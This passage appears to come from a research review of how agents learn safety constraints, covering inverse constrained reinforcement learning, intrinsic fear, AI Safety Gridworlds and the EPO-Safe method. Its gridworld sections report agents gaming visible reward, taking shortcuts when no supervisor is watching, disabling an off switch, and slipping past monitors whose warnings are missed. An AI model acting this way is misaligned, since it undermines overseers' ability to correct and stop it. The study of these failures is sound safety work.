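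However, a flag may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the quality of the rule. If the agent fails most tasks that involve cooling an object, whatever advice it reads, even a good rule about cooling will be flagged because the agent retrieves it for those tasks. A new rule drawn from their trajectories will probably also concern cooling and be flagged for the same reason, so a parent and its descendant can both be flagged without sharing an error. The flags are also noisy, since a rule needs only three retrievals to qualify, and a single failure among three tasks changes the success rate by 33 points. Wang and colleagues don't give the group sizes and say that they haven't checked the totals against the original logs. They describe the result as an association, but the evidence may be too weak to support even that.

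Two smaller experiments controlled the content of the memory. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one with a wrong rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks, solving 23% without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The content clearly mattered, but mostly because the correct skills helped. With the wrong skills, the model solved about one task fewer than with none. The skills stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether an error would reappear in a newly written skill.

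In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 screened new skills before the agent could store them. This raised the abstraction memory's WebShop score from 38.7% to 46.0%, which suggests that good screening helps. But when the researchers added the screened skills to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. If the screening worked, those skills were mostly sound, so stored text can apparently do harm without being wrong, perhaps by crowding out guidance that suits the task better. The researchers gave no estimate of how much the scores in either experiment would vary if it were repeated.

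Error reproduction is therefore plausible but undemonstrated. To test it properly, researchers would give an agent a rule they know is faulty, let it work with the rule for a while, and then delete the rule. They would compare the rules the agent wrote next with those of an agent that had done the same tasks without the faulty rule. If the fault reappeared only in the first agent's rules, it must have come through the trajectories.

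### What discarding would do to a constraint

Anti-Persistence also discards good rules, and Wang and colleagues suggest that outside verification might justify keeping some of them. Constraints are the obvious ones to keep. In their experiments, the agent chose warnings about past mistakes in only 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. In the rest, it read raw trajectories or advice drawn from successes. Even when it chose warnings, it normally worked from the five most similar failures, so an accident in a different kind of task could easily be missing.

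This selection seems to work well for household chores and shopping. But an agent on a shared server needs the warning about running jobs before every deletion. If it learned about them from one accident, it would receive the warning only when it looked for mistakes and happened to retrieve that trajectory.

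## Inferring constraints from behaviour that already respects them

People write warnings after an accident, or at least after noticing a mistake. Careful behaviour can also be evidence of a constraint. For example, an engineer might always wait for the test job to finish before deleting the build directory, even though deleting it sooner would save an hour.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints from the behaviour of someone who already respects them. It doesn't need accidents to learn from, but somebody has to supply an estimate of what the observed person stood to gain, and the method assumes that the person was trying to gain it.

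### Constrained decision processes and their inverse

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c and a limit b to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent looks for the policy that maximises its expected reward while its expected cost stays within the limit:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later steps less weight. Suppose γ is 1 and each crashed job has a cost of 1. If b is 0.01, the agent may crash one job per hundred tasks on average. This constraint is soft because it allows a crash in any particular task. If b is 0, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never take an action that has a cost. Most of the methods below learn hard constraints.

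In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) define the inverse problem. The learner has the reward, the cost limit and a set of trajectories from an agent that does as well as it can under the constraint. The learner has to find a cost function under which those trajectories would be optimal.

The older field of inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour rather than constraints. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to write down, as in "reach the destination quickly", while the list of things to avoid on the way is long and partly unspoken. A constraint kept separate from the reward can also apply to agents with other goals, as a speed limit applies to drivers with different destinations.

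### The most likely constraint

The basic method comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the demonstrator usually picks trajectories with a high reward but sometimes settles for less. Under a set of constraints C, a permitted trajectory ξ has the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories. A forbidden trajectory has probability zero. Adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks makes Z(C) smaller, which makes every demonstration more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding any demonstration. It gains support by ruling out high-reward trajectories that the demonstrator never took.

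Without further restrictions, the constraint set that fits best is always the one that forbids everything nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit too little. Another option, also set out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set from the measure of fit. The penalty plays much the same role as L(H) in the minimum description length (MDL) sum.

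Each small constraint can forbid a state, an action or a feature. In the deleted-directory example, banning one folder is like a state constraint, and banning deletion while a job is reading the folder is like a feature constraint. Only the feature constraint carries over to other folders, and only if the designer has included "a job is reading this" among the features.

In a test with 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had estimated the reward beforehand from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but left some of its cells unmarked and marked three free cells as forbidden. Marking the remaining obstacle cells would have improved the fit too little, because the cells already marked made visits to them unlikely. On a simulated grid, the method similarly missed a ban on moving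 diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way, so the demonstrations contained almost no evidence of the ban.

### Ten walks down the long corridor

A small example shows both how strong this evidence can be and what it leaves open. Two corridors connect a start to a goal. The short one runs straight and takes four steps. The long one runs alongside it, behind a wall, and takes six. Each step costs 1, so the rewards are −4 and −6. Without constraints, the probability of taking the long corridor is

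exp(−6) / (exp(−4) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.12

If the demonstrator takes the long corridor ten times in a row, the probability of all ten choices without a constraint is 0.119¹⁰, or about 6 in 10 billion. A constraint that closes the short corridor raises that probability to 1. Something in the short corridor is probably forbidden, but the corridor has three cells between the start and the goal, and closing any one of them has the same effect.

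| Forbidden cells | Probability of the ten demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | About 6 in 10 billion |
| First cell of the short corridor | 1 |
| Second cell | 1 |
| Third cell | 1 |
| All three | 1 |
| Any cell of the long corridor | 0 |

More demonstrations through the long corridor wouldn't show which cell of the short corridor is hazardous. Penalising larger sets of forbidden cells would favour forbidding one cell over forbidding all three, but it wouldn't identify the right one. The choice makes no difference until the task changes. Suppose the hazard is in the third cell and the learner has forbidden the first. If its next task is to fetch something from the third cell, starting from the goal, it will walk into the hazard. It will also refuse tasks in the first cell, which is safe. A demonstration that starts or ends inside the short corridor would help, because it would show that some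 of the cells are safe.

In minimum description length (MDL) terms, each walk takes about 3.07 bits to record without the constraint and none with it. A constraint that takes 40 bits to state therefore shortens the total description after 14 walks, even if none of them involves an accident.

However, this treats the walks as independent, as Scobee and Sastry's formula does. If the demonstrator chose the long corridor once and then kept to it out of habit, ten walks provide little more evidence than one. Their stopping rule doesn't guard against small samples either, because it measures the improvement per demonstration. In this example the improvement is about 2.1 nats, well above the 0.1 threshold in their experiments. A single walk would therefore be enough for the method to infer that a cell is forbidden, although an unconstrained walker takes the long corridor about one time in eight.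 In their grid tests, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

### Replacing the list of cells with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's method considers candidate constraints one by one and needs a model of how actions change the state. Neither is practical for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network that takes a state and an action and gives a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps:

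1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the network's current constraints.
2. Compare the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations, and adjust the network to allow more of what the demonstrator did and less of what only the agent did.

If the agent finds a high-reward shortcut that the demonstrator never used, the second step rules it out. When the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations, the two adjustments cancel and learning stops. An extra term pushes the network's outputs towards 1, to impose as few constraints as possible.

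In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and earned points for crossing certain tiles. But it could earn more by stepping back and forth over one tile than by completing laps. Demonstrations of completed laps were enough for the method to close this loophole.

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether a learned constraint transfers to other agents. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant learned from demonstrations not to walk back past a certain line. They applied the same constraint to a simple point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle, and to an Ant with two disabled legs. In both cases, agents trained with this constraint matched the expert's reward on average over five runs.

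Constraints from two rival methods also prevented every violation, but the agents got less reward than one trained without any constraints, apparently because the constraints forbade too much. One of the rival methods had done as well as Anwar and Malik's on the original Ant, so its fault showed only when the body and the task changed, and even then only in the reward, not in the number of violations.

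This transfer test was still fairly easy because the line stayed in the same place and the constraint depended on a single coordinate. For the point-shaped robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the network on position alone, so they had already chosen which features it could use.

Later tests were less favourable. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on simulated robots and on a highway simulation based on recorded traffic. The paper's own method learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one. The table shows how often agents broke the true constraint in 100 test runs after learning from demonstrations that respected it.

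| Environment | Anwar and Malik's method | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged robot) | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed limit | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance to other cars | 41% | 31% |

Liu and colleagues changed some of the rewards and the robots' dynamics, so their results don't count as failed replications of the earlier experiments. But both methods often missed very simple constraints, such as a line the robot must not cross or a maximum speed.

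### Rules or preferences

In the corridor example, each step had a reward of −1 and nothing else mattered. Suppose the short corridor is also noisy, and the demonstrator dislikes the noise as much as six extra steps. Its reward is then −10 for her, and she takes the long corridor with probability 0.98 even without a constraint. The probability that she does so ten times in a row is 0.83, so the noise explains her behaviour almost as well as a ban would. An observer who leaves out the noise will conclude that the short corridor is off limits. Liu and colleagues note that various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. ICRL methods generally deal with this by assuming that the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints.

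Watching people with different preferences can help tell a rule from a preference. If people who like noise also avoid a noisy corridor, a ban becomes more plausible. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried this on small grids with two simulated walkers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The method received ten trajectories from each walker, without labels identifying which walker had produced them. It sorted the trajectories into two groups, estimated each group's preferences and looked for cells that, if forbidden, would make all the trajectories more likely.

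Over 50 repetitions, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average, and 86.9% of the cells it marked were forbidden. A version that treated all the walkers as one group did nearly as well, at 93.5% and 85.7%. The difference is small compared with the variation between repetitions, so separating the preferences seems to have added little here. The false positives were cells that neither walker had visited. Walkers with different preferences can reveal more of the grid, but a place that they all have an ordinary reason to avoid will still look forbidden.

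Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, don't assume a known reward. Their method, transferable constraint learning, first infers one overall reward that explains the demonstrations and then splits it in two:

overall reward = task reward + remainder

The task reward may use only features the designer has chosen, and it must explain as much of the behaviour as possible. The part it can't explain becomes the constraint. For a new task, the designer writes a new task reward and keeps the old constraint as a penalty.

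In Jang and colleagues' main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had starts and goals similar to those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random ones. The method's success rate, counting only runs that reached the goal without a violation, was as high as 89.1%. With unfamiliar objects, success rates fell drastically for three of the five rival methods, including Anwar and Malik's. Jang and colleagues report a gap of up to 72% between their method and Anwar and Malik's, but don't say whether they mean percentage points. A real robot arm that had learned with a bar also carried a T-shaped object.

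This is a better test of transfer than a fixed line, because a new object moves differently on the tray and the agent has to keep it upright in a new way. But the designer partly determined what would count as a constraint by choosing the features that the task reward could depend on. In the tray task, these were only the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything the demonstrations showed about tilting had to end up in the constraint. For the engineer who waits, a designer might list compilation and time as the task features. Her wish not to disturb a running job would then count as a constraint, but so would her habit of compiling only after lunch.

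### Comparing demonstrations with more profitable runs

*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats the problem as one of incomplete labels. Everything in the demonstrations is allowed. The learner also generates its own trajectories and keeps those that earn clearly more reward than the demonstrations. Each one probably violates a constraint somewhere, but most of its steps may be harmless.

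To find the steps that violate the constraint, the method measures how far each state lies from the nearest demonstrated states. It labels states beyond a chosen distance as forbidden and trains a neural network to separate them from the demonstrated ones. The learner then generates new trajectories under the updated constraint, and the cycle repeats.

When the demonstrations can't settle which unvisited states are forbidden, the answer depends largely on the distance threshold. In the corridor example, each of the short corridor's three cells is one step from a cell the demonstrator visited, measured through the wall. A threshold below one step forbids all three cells, and any higher threshold forbids none. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the threshold can be tricky, and that a threshold of zero forbids nearly every unvisited state.

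In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm had to infer from 30 demonstrations that its user wanted it to move more slowly than it could. With the learned constraint, it moved too fast in 3.47% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and Malik's method. In another test, the arm had to learn from ten demonstrations to avoid tall cylinders. The learned constraint covered 94.2% of the forbidden space, but only 47.6% of the space it covered was forbidden. The arm entered forbidden space in fewer than 1% of steps, at least partly because it also avoided a great deal of safe space.

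Peng and Billard also moved the starts and goals in a task with four cups on a table. They report that the arm still avoided the cups, but give no figures for this test.

### Choosing how strict to be

If the demonstrations don't show how broad a constraint should be, a designer can still choose whether to err on the strict or the loose side. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user set a confidence level, such as 90%. The method looks for a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

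The method estimates a distribution for how acceptable each trajectory is and uses a low value from that distribution instead of the average. Suppose that three demonstrations support a trajectory and none count against it. With the beta distribution that the method uses, the average is 0.80, but the value that the true acceptability has a 90% chance of exceeding is only 0.56. With 18 supporting demonstrations, the two figures are 0.95 and 0.89. The constraint therefore starts out strict and loosens as evidence accumulates.

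The designer can also use the method to test whether there are enough demonstrations. They set a target reward and train an agent under the inferred constraint. If the agent falls short, the constraint may be too strict because there were too few demonstrations, so the designer collects more. This could go on indefinitely if no safe agent could reach the target.

At a confidence level of 70%, violation rates fell below 30% during training in four of five simulated robot environments, but not in the pendulum. In another experiment, with 150 demonstrations, Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence level in steps from 30% to 90%, and violations became rarer but the agent received less reward. With the confidence level fixed at 80%, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations increased the reward.

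A stated confidence level helps anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it covers only the risk that the learned constraint is too lenient, not the risk that it is too strict. A constraint that forbids everything is certain to be strict enough. The level also depends on the assumed reward and on demonstrations from the same environment. The main experiments didn't test whether a constraint learned with 90% confidence in one environment can be trusted as much in another.

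### When the demonstrations are the agent's own runs

All of these methods assume a demonstrator who knows the constraint and gives up reward to respect it. An agent's own record doesn't fit that assumption. The coding agent didn't know about running jobs when it deleted the directory, and its 199 harmless deletions were harmless because nobody happened to need the files.

Feeding the whole record into Scobee and Sastry's method would make matters worse. The method cannot infer a constraint that any demonstration violates, so the deletion that crashed the job would count as proof that deleting during a job is allowed, however many careful runs the record also contained. Scobee and Sastry list this as a limitation, and suggest that allowing for occasional violations would help with data that nobody has labelled as successes or failures.

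Methods based on neural networks tolerate more violations in the demonstrations, but only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues added random actions to their demonstrations so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the trained agents broke the constraint more often and collected less reward. Their version of Anwar and Malik's method was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%.

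Someone therefore has to remove the unacceptable runs first. For their standard demonstrations, Liu and colleagues checked every run against the true constraint, which is fine for a benchmark but requires already knowing the constraint to be inferred. In practice, the labeller has to recognise a violation without being able to state the rule, which is often possible. The colleague whose job crashed can say which deletion was unacceptable even if she has never thought about a general policy. A task-success label can't replace her judgement, because the project compiled despite the unacceptable deletion.

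Labels also have to be very accurate for methods that don't tolerate violations. In the corridor example, an agent that doesn't know about the hazard takes the short corridor in about 88 of 100 runs. If a labeller catches 95% of these, about four remain, and any one of them stops Scobee and Sastry's method from inferring a ban on the short corridor. If the labeller catches all 88, the remaining 12 look like a careful walker's runs and the method infers the ban, but only because the labeller has already removed every run that broke it.

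An agent that already follows a mistaken constraint creates the opposite problem. The agent that had stored "never delete anything" compiled into a new folder every time, even though deleting the old one would have earned more reward. An ICRL method cannot distinguish this from a demonstrator giving up reward to respect a real ban. The more often the agent obeys the mistaken rule, the stronger the apparent evidence for it, and a labeller who checks only for harm will find nothing to remove.

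None of the experiments described here involved a language-model agent. Applying ICRL to one would require a numerical reward for ordinary work and a set of features for expressing constraints, and the coding agent has neither. Labels for whole runs would also leave some of the original ambiguity, because rejecting a walk down the short corridor doesn't show which cell was dangerous. A signal attached to the step that caused the danger would identify the cell.

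## Learning what to avoid from danger signals

A danger signal marks an action as unsafe and is separate from the reward for the task. It doesn't include a reason, so the agent has to work out which other actions to avoid. Earlier methods used danger signals to adjust an agent's weights, while a more recent one uses them to write rules for a language model.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses agents that keep repeating accidents they had already learned to avoid. These agents use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that trains on the agent's experience to estimate how much total reward each action will bring. Once the agent reliably avoids an accident, hardly any examples of it remain in the training data, so the network forgets how bad it was and the agent drifts back towards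 it. Lipton and colleagues pointed out that a large penalty for accidents doesn't solve this, because the penalised examples disappear too.

A simple game shows how an agent can stop avoiding a danger it had learned to avoid. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but dies if she walks off the edge. A deep Q-network (DQN) quickly learned to turn back in time, but with further training it switched to always walking uphill.

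Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second neural network that predicts accidents:

1. After an accident, the agent stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that attempt as safe. The fear radius is the number of states that it marks as dangerous.
2. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. It learns to estimate F(s), the probability that an accident will soon follow state s.
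3. The DQN trains towards a target that is lower for actions that lead to dangerous states.

For an action that earns the reward r and leads to the state s′, the target is

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

where max Q(s′, a′) is the most reward the DQN expects from s′ onwards, and λ sets the strength of the fear. In the hill game, λ was 40 and the reward was at most 1 per step. A state with a 50% chance of an accident therefore lowered the target by 20, as much as the player could earn in 20 steps at the top. The dangerous states stay in memory, so they make up half of the second network's training data however rare accidents become.

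Agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying in the hill game within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the fear radius made a large difference. With a radius of five steps, the warning sometimes came only when the pole was already certain to fall, so Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps. But a wider radius also marks more harmless steps as dangerous. For example, if the test job had crashed immediately, a radius of five would have marked the coding agent's deletion and the four commands before it as dangerous, even though those four may only have listed files.

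A large enough reward can also outweigh the fear. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with intrinsic fear scored more points than ordinary DQNs but died about as often, perhaps because they had found a strategy that traded lives for points. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) write that penalties are generally difficult to set, because a robot moves recklessly if the penalty for a collision is low and hardly explores if it is high. They train a network to learn limits on the agent's actions from examples of actions after which it could still recover, such as braking in time, and actions after which a crash was inevitable. A program then replaces any action outside the limits with the nearest permitted one.

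Research on fear in reinforcement learning has continued, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025). These methods change an agent's weights, but most agents based on language models have fixed weights.

### Small worlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents respect constraints that the reward leaves out. In several of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A second score, the performance function, also takes safety into account, but the agent never sees it. In one world, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, lowers the performance score by ten points but brings no extra penalty in the reward the agent sees.

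Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it can't observe. In their tests, two deep reinforcement learning agents learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two differed.

Language models have similar trouble. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four of them on text versions of these worlds. In one world, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, but only when the supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward there and 13.4 points of hidden performance. Training smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores.

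An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a world that tests whether agents resist an off switch, because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect and walked into it.

### EPO-Safe: rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave language models a small part of the missing information. For every step, the agent receives one bit that indicates whether the action was dangerous, without the hidden score or an explanation. The method, called EPO-Safe, repeats four steps:

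1. The model reads a description of the world and a written specification, which is a short set of rules. It then plans a whole attempt in one call. The initial specification only tells it to navigate to the target efficiently.
2. A program carries out the plan and records the visible reward and any warnings.
3. After several attempts, the model looks at which actions preceded warnings and how the attempts without warnings differed. It forms hypotheses about the danger and writes a new specification of up to ten rules.
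4. The new specification replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The aim is to maximise visible reward with no warnings. In terms of a constrained Markov decision process, the cost is the number of warnings and the limit is zero. The language model tries to reason its way to a good set of rules rather than solving this problem mathematically.

EPO-Safe passes only the specification from one round to the next, whereas Anti-Persistence keeps the trajectories and discards the guidance. EPO-Safe also brings back the problem that intrinsic fear tried to solve, because once a rule works, later attempts contain no warnings that support it. With no store of dangerous examples, EPO-Safe relies on the model to copy the rule into each new specification. The experiments were too short to show how long the model would keep doing so.

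Gallego tested EPO-Safe in five of the grid worlds, with three rounds of three attempts, and in five text scenarios, with three rounds of five attempts. He ran every experiment with three random seeds on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The main baseline is an adaptation of Reflexion that reflects on visible reward alone. It goes through the same loop and receives the same questions about safety, but after every attempt it is told that there were no safety warnings, even when the attempt was dangerous. Another baseline keeps the initial instruction throughout. The table gives the median hidden performance in the last round.

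| World or scenario | Claude, fixed instruction | Claude, reward-only reflection | Claude, EPO-Safe | Gemini, fixed instruction | Gemini, reward-only reflection | Gemini, EPO-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | 38 | 35 | 43 | 35 | 35 | 43 |
| Off Switch | 38 | 38 | 42 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent Supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
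| Whisky & Gold | −4 | 44 | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 |
| Database migration | 37 | 38 | 46 | 37 | 37 | 46 |
| Deployment pipeline | 47 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| Compliance review | 15 | 39 | 39 | 15 | 39 | 39 |
| Ticket handling | −10 | −1 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Coding plugin | −8 | 43 | 43 | −8 | 43 | 43 |

The warnings made the clearest difference where the unsafe action increased the visible reward. In Side Effects, the world with the box, the direct route earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones. A detour that keeps the box out of the corner takes two more steps and scores 43 on both. An agent that sees only the visible reward would therefore favour the direct route, and one reward-only specification included the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction". EPO-Safe found the detour in all three Gemini runs and two of the three Claude runs. In another task, an agent handling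 support tickets earned three visible points for closing a ticket without resolving it and one for resolving it. With reward-only reflection, Gemini closed every ticket without resolving any, which earned 30 visible points and a hidden score of −10.

Agents didn't need a separate danger signal to learn what to avoid in Whisky & Gold, the coding-plugin scenario and the compliance review. The unsafe action in each also reduced the visible reward, and reward-only reflection did just as well as EPO-Safe. Drinking the whisky earns five points but randomises 90% of the agent's later actions, so the agent usually fails to reach the goal. In the compliance review, skimming documents earned 27 visible points, while reading them properly earned 39.

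Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The table supports this clearly only for Boat Race. In several other rows, reward-only reflection scored much better than the fixed instruction.

The hidden score is less useful in Off Switch and the deployment pipeline because it equals the visible reward, so only the warnings show whether the agent avoided being interrupted. Interruptions also make Gemini's score of 14 in Off Switch hard to interpret, since a safe agent would average 14 if it scored 42 on one attempt and the other two counted as zero.

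### Why the boat turned round

In Boat Race, the agent moves around a ring of eight cells for 20 steps. Every second cell contains an arrow. The agent gains three points each time it enters an arrow cell clockwise and loses one point on every step, so clockwise laps earn 10 × 3 − 20 = 10 visible points. The hidden score adds one point for each clockwise step and subtracts one for each counterclockwise step, so the same laps score 20. With the fixed instruction, both models went clockwise from the start.

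With reward-only reflection, Claude usually abandoned this safe default. In the run that Gallego reports round by round, the hidden score fell from 20 to 0 and then to −10. He describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to 0 and then to −5. A more likely cause is that the reflection step calls for an updated specification after every round, even when nothing needs to change. Ten points was already the maximum visible reward, because an agent can't enter arrow cells clockwise on two steps in a row, so a new route could not score higher.

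The model also seems not to have used evidence in its own record. The scores in the middle round are consistent with one clockwise attempt that earned 10 visible points and two bad attempts that earned −5 each. This evidence should have been enough to return it to clockwise laps, but its average score in the last round was −5.

EPO-Safe finished with a hidden score of 20 in all three Claude runs, but warnings can't fully explain why it kept its approach, because it received none in the run reported round by round. After the first round of that run, both methods therefore had essentially the same information, and which one changed its approach may have been due to chance.

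A variant of EPO-Safe provides better evidence that warnings help. It tells the agent that an attempt was dangerous, but not at which step. This agent also turned the wrong way in its second round, but after 45 warnings it returned to clockwise laps in the third. The reward-only agent made the same mistake and didn't recover. Warnings don't guarantee recovery, though, since one Gemini run of EPO-Safe ended with a hidden score of 2.7 and 26 warnings.

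### The missing points in Absent Supervisor

In Absent Supervisor, EPO-Safe had a median score of 41 on Gemini and 25 on Claude, according to the results table in Gallego's paper. Gallego writes in the text that it reached 41 on both models, but 41 was Claude's best run, and its worst was 17. The reward-only agent also had a median of 41 on Gemini, but its worst run scored 17, while EPO-Safe's worst scored 41.

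An attempt in this world has a hidden score of 41 if the agent walks around the forbidden tile and 17 if it takes the shortcut across it. Claude's three averages therefore imply that it avoided the tile in all three final attempts of one run, one attempt of another and none of the third. It took the shortcut in the other five of the nine attempts but received only one warning for them.

This happened because a warning appears only if the hidden score is lower than the visible reward. When the supervisor is present, the visible reward already includes the penalty, so no warning appears. Gallego correctly reports that EPO-Safe on Claude had a median of zero warnings in every grid world, but this doesn't mean it behaved safely in all of them.

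### False alarms

Gallego also used Claude and the five grid worlds to test monitors that raise false alarms. Each harmless step triggered a warning with a fixed probability between 5% and 50%, and the model was told that warnings might occasionally be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the agent lost an average of 15% of its hidden performance.

Losses varied widely around the average. Scores in Off Switch and Whisky & Gold did not fall at any of the rates tested. In Side Effects, the score fell by only 19%, from 43 to 35, once the rate reached 10%, but 35 is the score for pushing the box into the corner, so the agent had completely lost the safe behaviour. The same happened in Absent Supervisor at a rate of 20%, where the score fell from 41 to 17, the score of an agent that always takes the shortcut. The starting score of 41 was also much higher than Claude's median of 25 in the main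 experiment.

Boat Race did worst at the lowest false-alarm rate, 5%, where its score fell from 20 to −10, but it recovered at higher rates. If the other four worlds kept their full scores at 5%, as Gallego's description implies, the average loss across the five worlds was about 30%, twice the loss at a 50% false-alarm rate. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model, whereas many prompt it to look for patterns. For example, one specification treated an action as dangerous only if it triggered warnings in at least two attempts at the same position.

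With three attempts, the probability that a harmless step receives at least two false alarms is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the false-alarm rate. At 5%, this is 0.7%, so the filter works very well. At 50%, it is 50%, and the filter would condemn half of the harmless steps. Careful filtering therefore probably doesn't explain the good results at that rate. In four of the five worlds, the agent could have reached the same score by ignoring the warnings altogether. The exception is Off Switch, where all of the agents without warnings scored 38 on Claude, while the agent with unreliable warnings still scored 42.

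### Missed and late warnings

Gallego expects missed dangers to cause more trouble than false alarms, though he didn't test monitors that miss dangers. He is probably right, because the reflection step looks for what the model did differently in attempts without warnings. A missed warning therefore counts as evidence that a dangerous action is safe. If a monitor misses half of all dangers, a dangerous action that the agent repeats in three attempts has a 12.5% chance of receiving no warning. If the specification requires two warnings in order to filter out false alarms, the chance of overlooking the danger rises to 50%.

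The reward-only agent shows what could happen if a monitor missed everything, because it is always told there were no warnings. It pushed the box into the corner and, when run on Claude, usually turned the boat round. An agent without a monitor might be more cautious than one repeatedly told there were no warnings, but none of the baselines separates the two.

Late warnings could mislead the agent in a different way. If the warning about the box arrived one step late, it would mark whatever the agent did next, and the model might write a rule against a harmless move. The variant with warnings for whole attempts avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the exact step. Gallego reports that it matched the main version in all environments, but he gives results only for Side Effects, Off Switch and Boat Race. Even this variant needs the warning to arrive before the model reflects, and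 people might not notice the crash of a colleague's test job until the agent has finished its task and moved on.

### Could the monitor's builder write the rule?

Gallego argues that someone who can build the monitor for EPO-Safe may still be unable to write the rule, because recognising a dangerous step is easier than explaining what makes it dangerous and what to do instead. For example, a person might notice that a push went wrong without being able to describe when pushing is safe.

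This is plausible for human reviewers, but the experiments don't test it, because a program computed every warning from the hidden score or from a condition Gallego defined. In Off Switch, the program issued a warning whenever the agent stepped on the button that disables interruptions. EPO-Safe learned a rule to avoid the button, which restates the condition for the warning.

In Side Effects, the monitor's builder already had a better rule than the one the agent found. Leike and colleagues penalised pushing the box into a corner or against a wall, while EPO-Safe learned that entering the box's cell is dangerous from the north and safe from the west. The learned rule works on the original grid, but if the box were next to an eastern wall, pushing it from the west could fail or trap it. To answer the objection that people who supply danger signals could write the rule themselves, researchers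 would need to have people who haven't been told the rule mark dangerous steps, then compare the agent's rule with the best one those people could write.

Gallego sees correct reasoning in the learned specifications, but the Off Switch rule describes the button as "a dangerous hazard". Pressing the button is a problem because it prevents a person from stopping the agent, not because the button harms anyone. An agent that has learned only to avoid a hazardous cell has no reason to avoid other ways of disabling the off switch.

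### Rules that stay in their own world

Gallego didn't test any specification outside the environment that produced it. The text scenarios show that the method can work in other settings, but the agent learned a new specification for each one. Some rules would be useless on a different map, such as the instruction in Off Switch's second specification to repeat a particular sequence of eight moves. The last specification in Side Effects was more general and recommended a detour around any hazardous cell, but the agent would still need to know which cells were hazardous.

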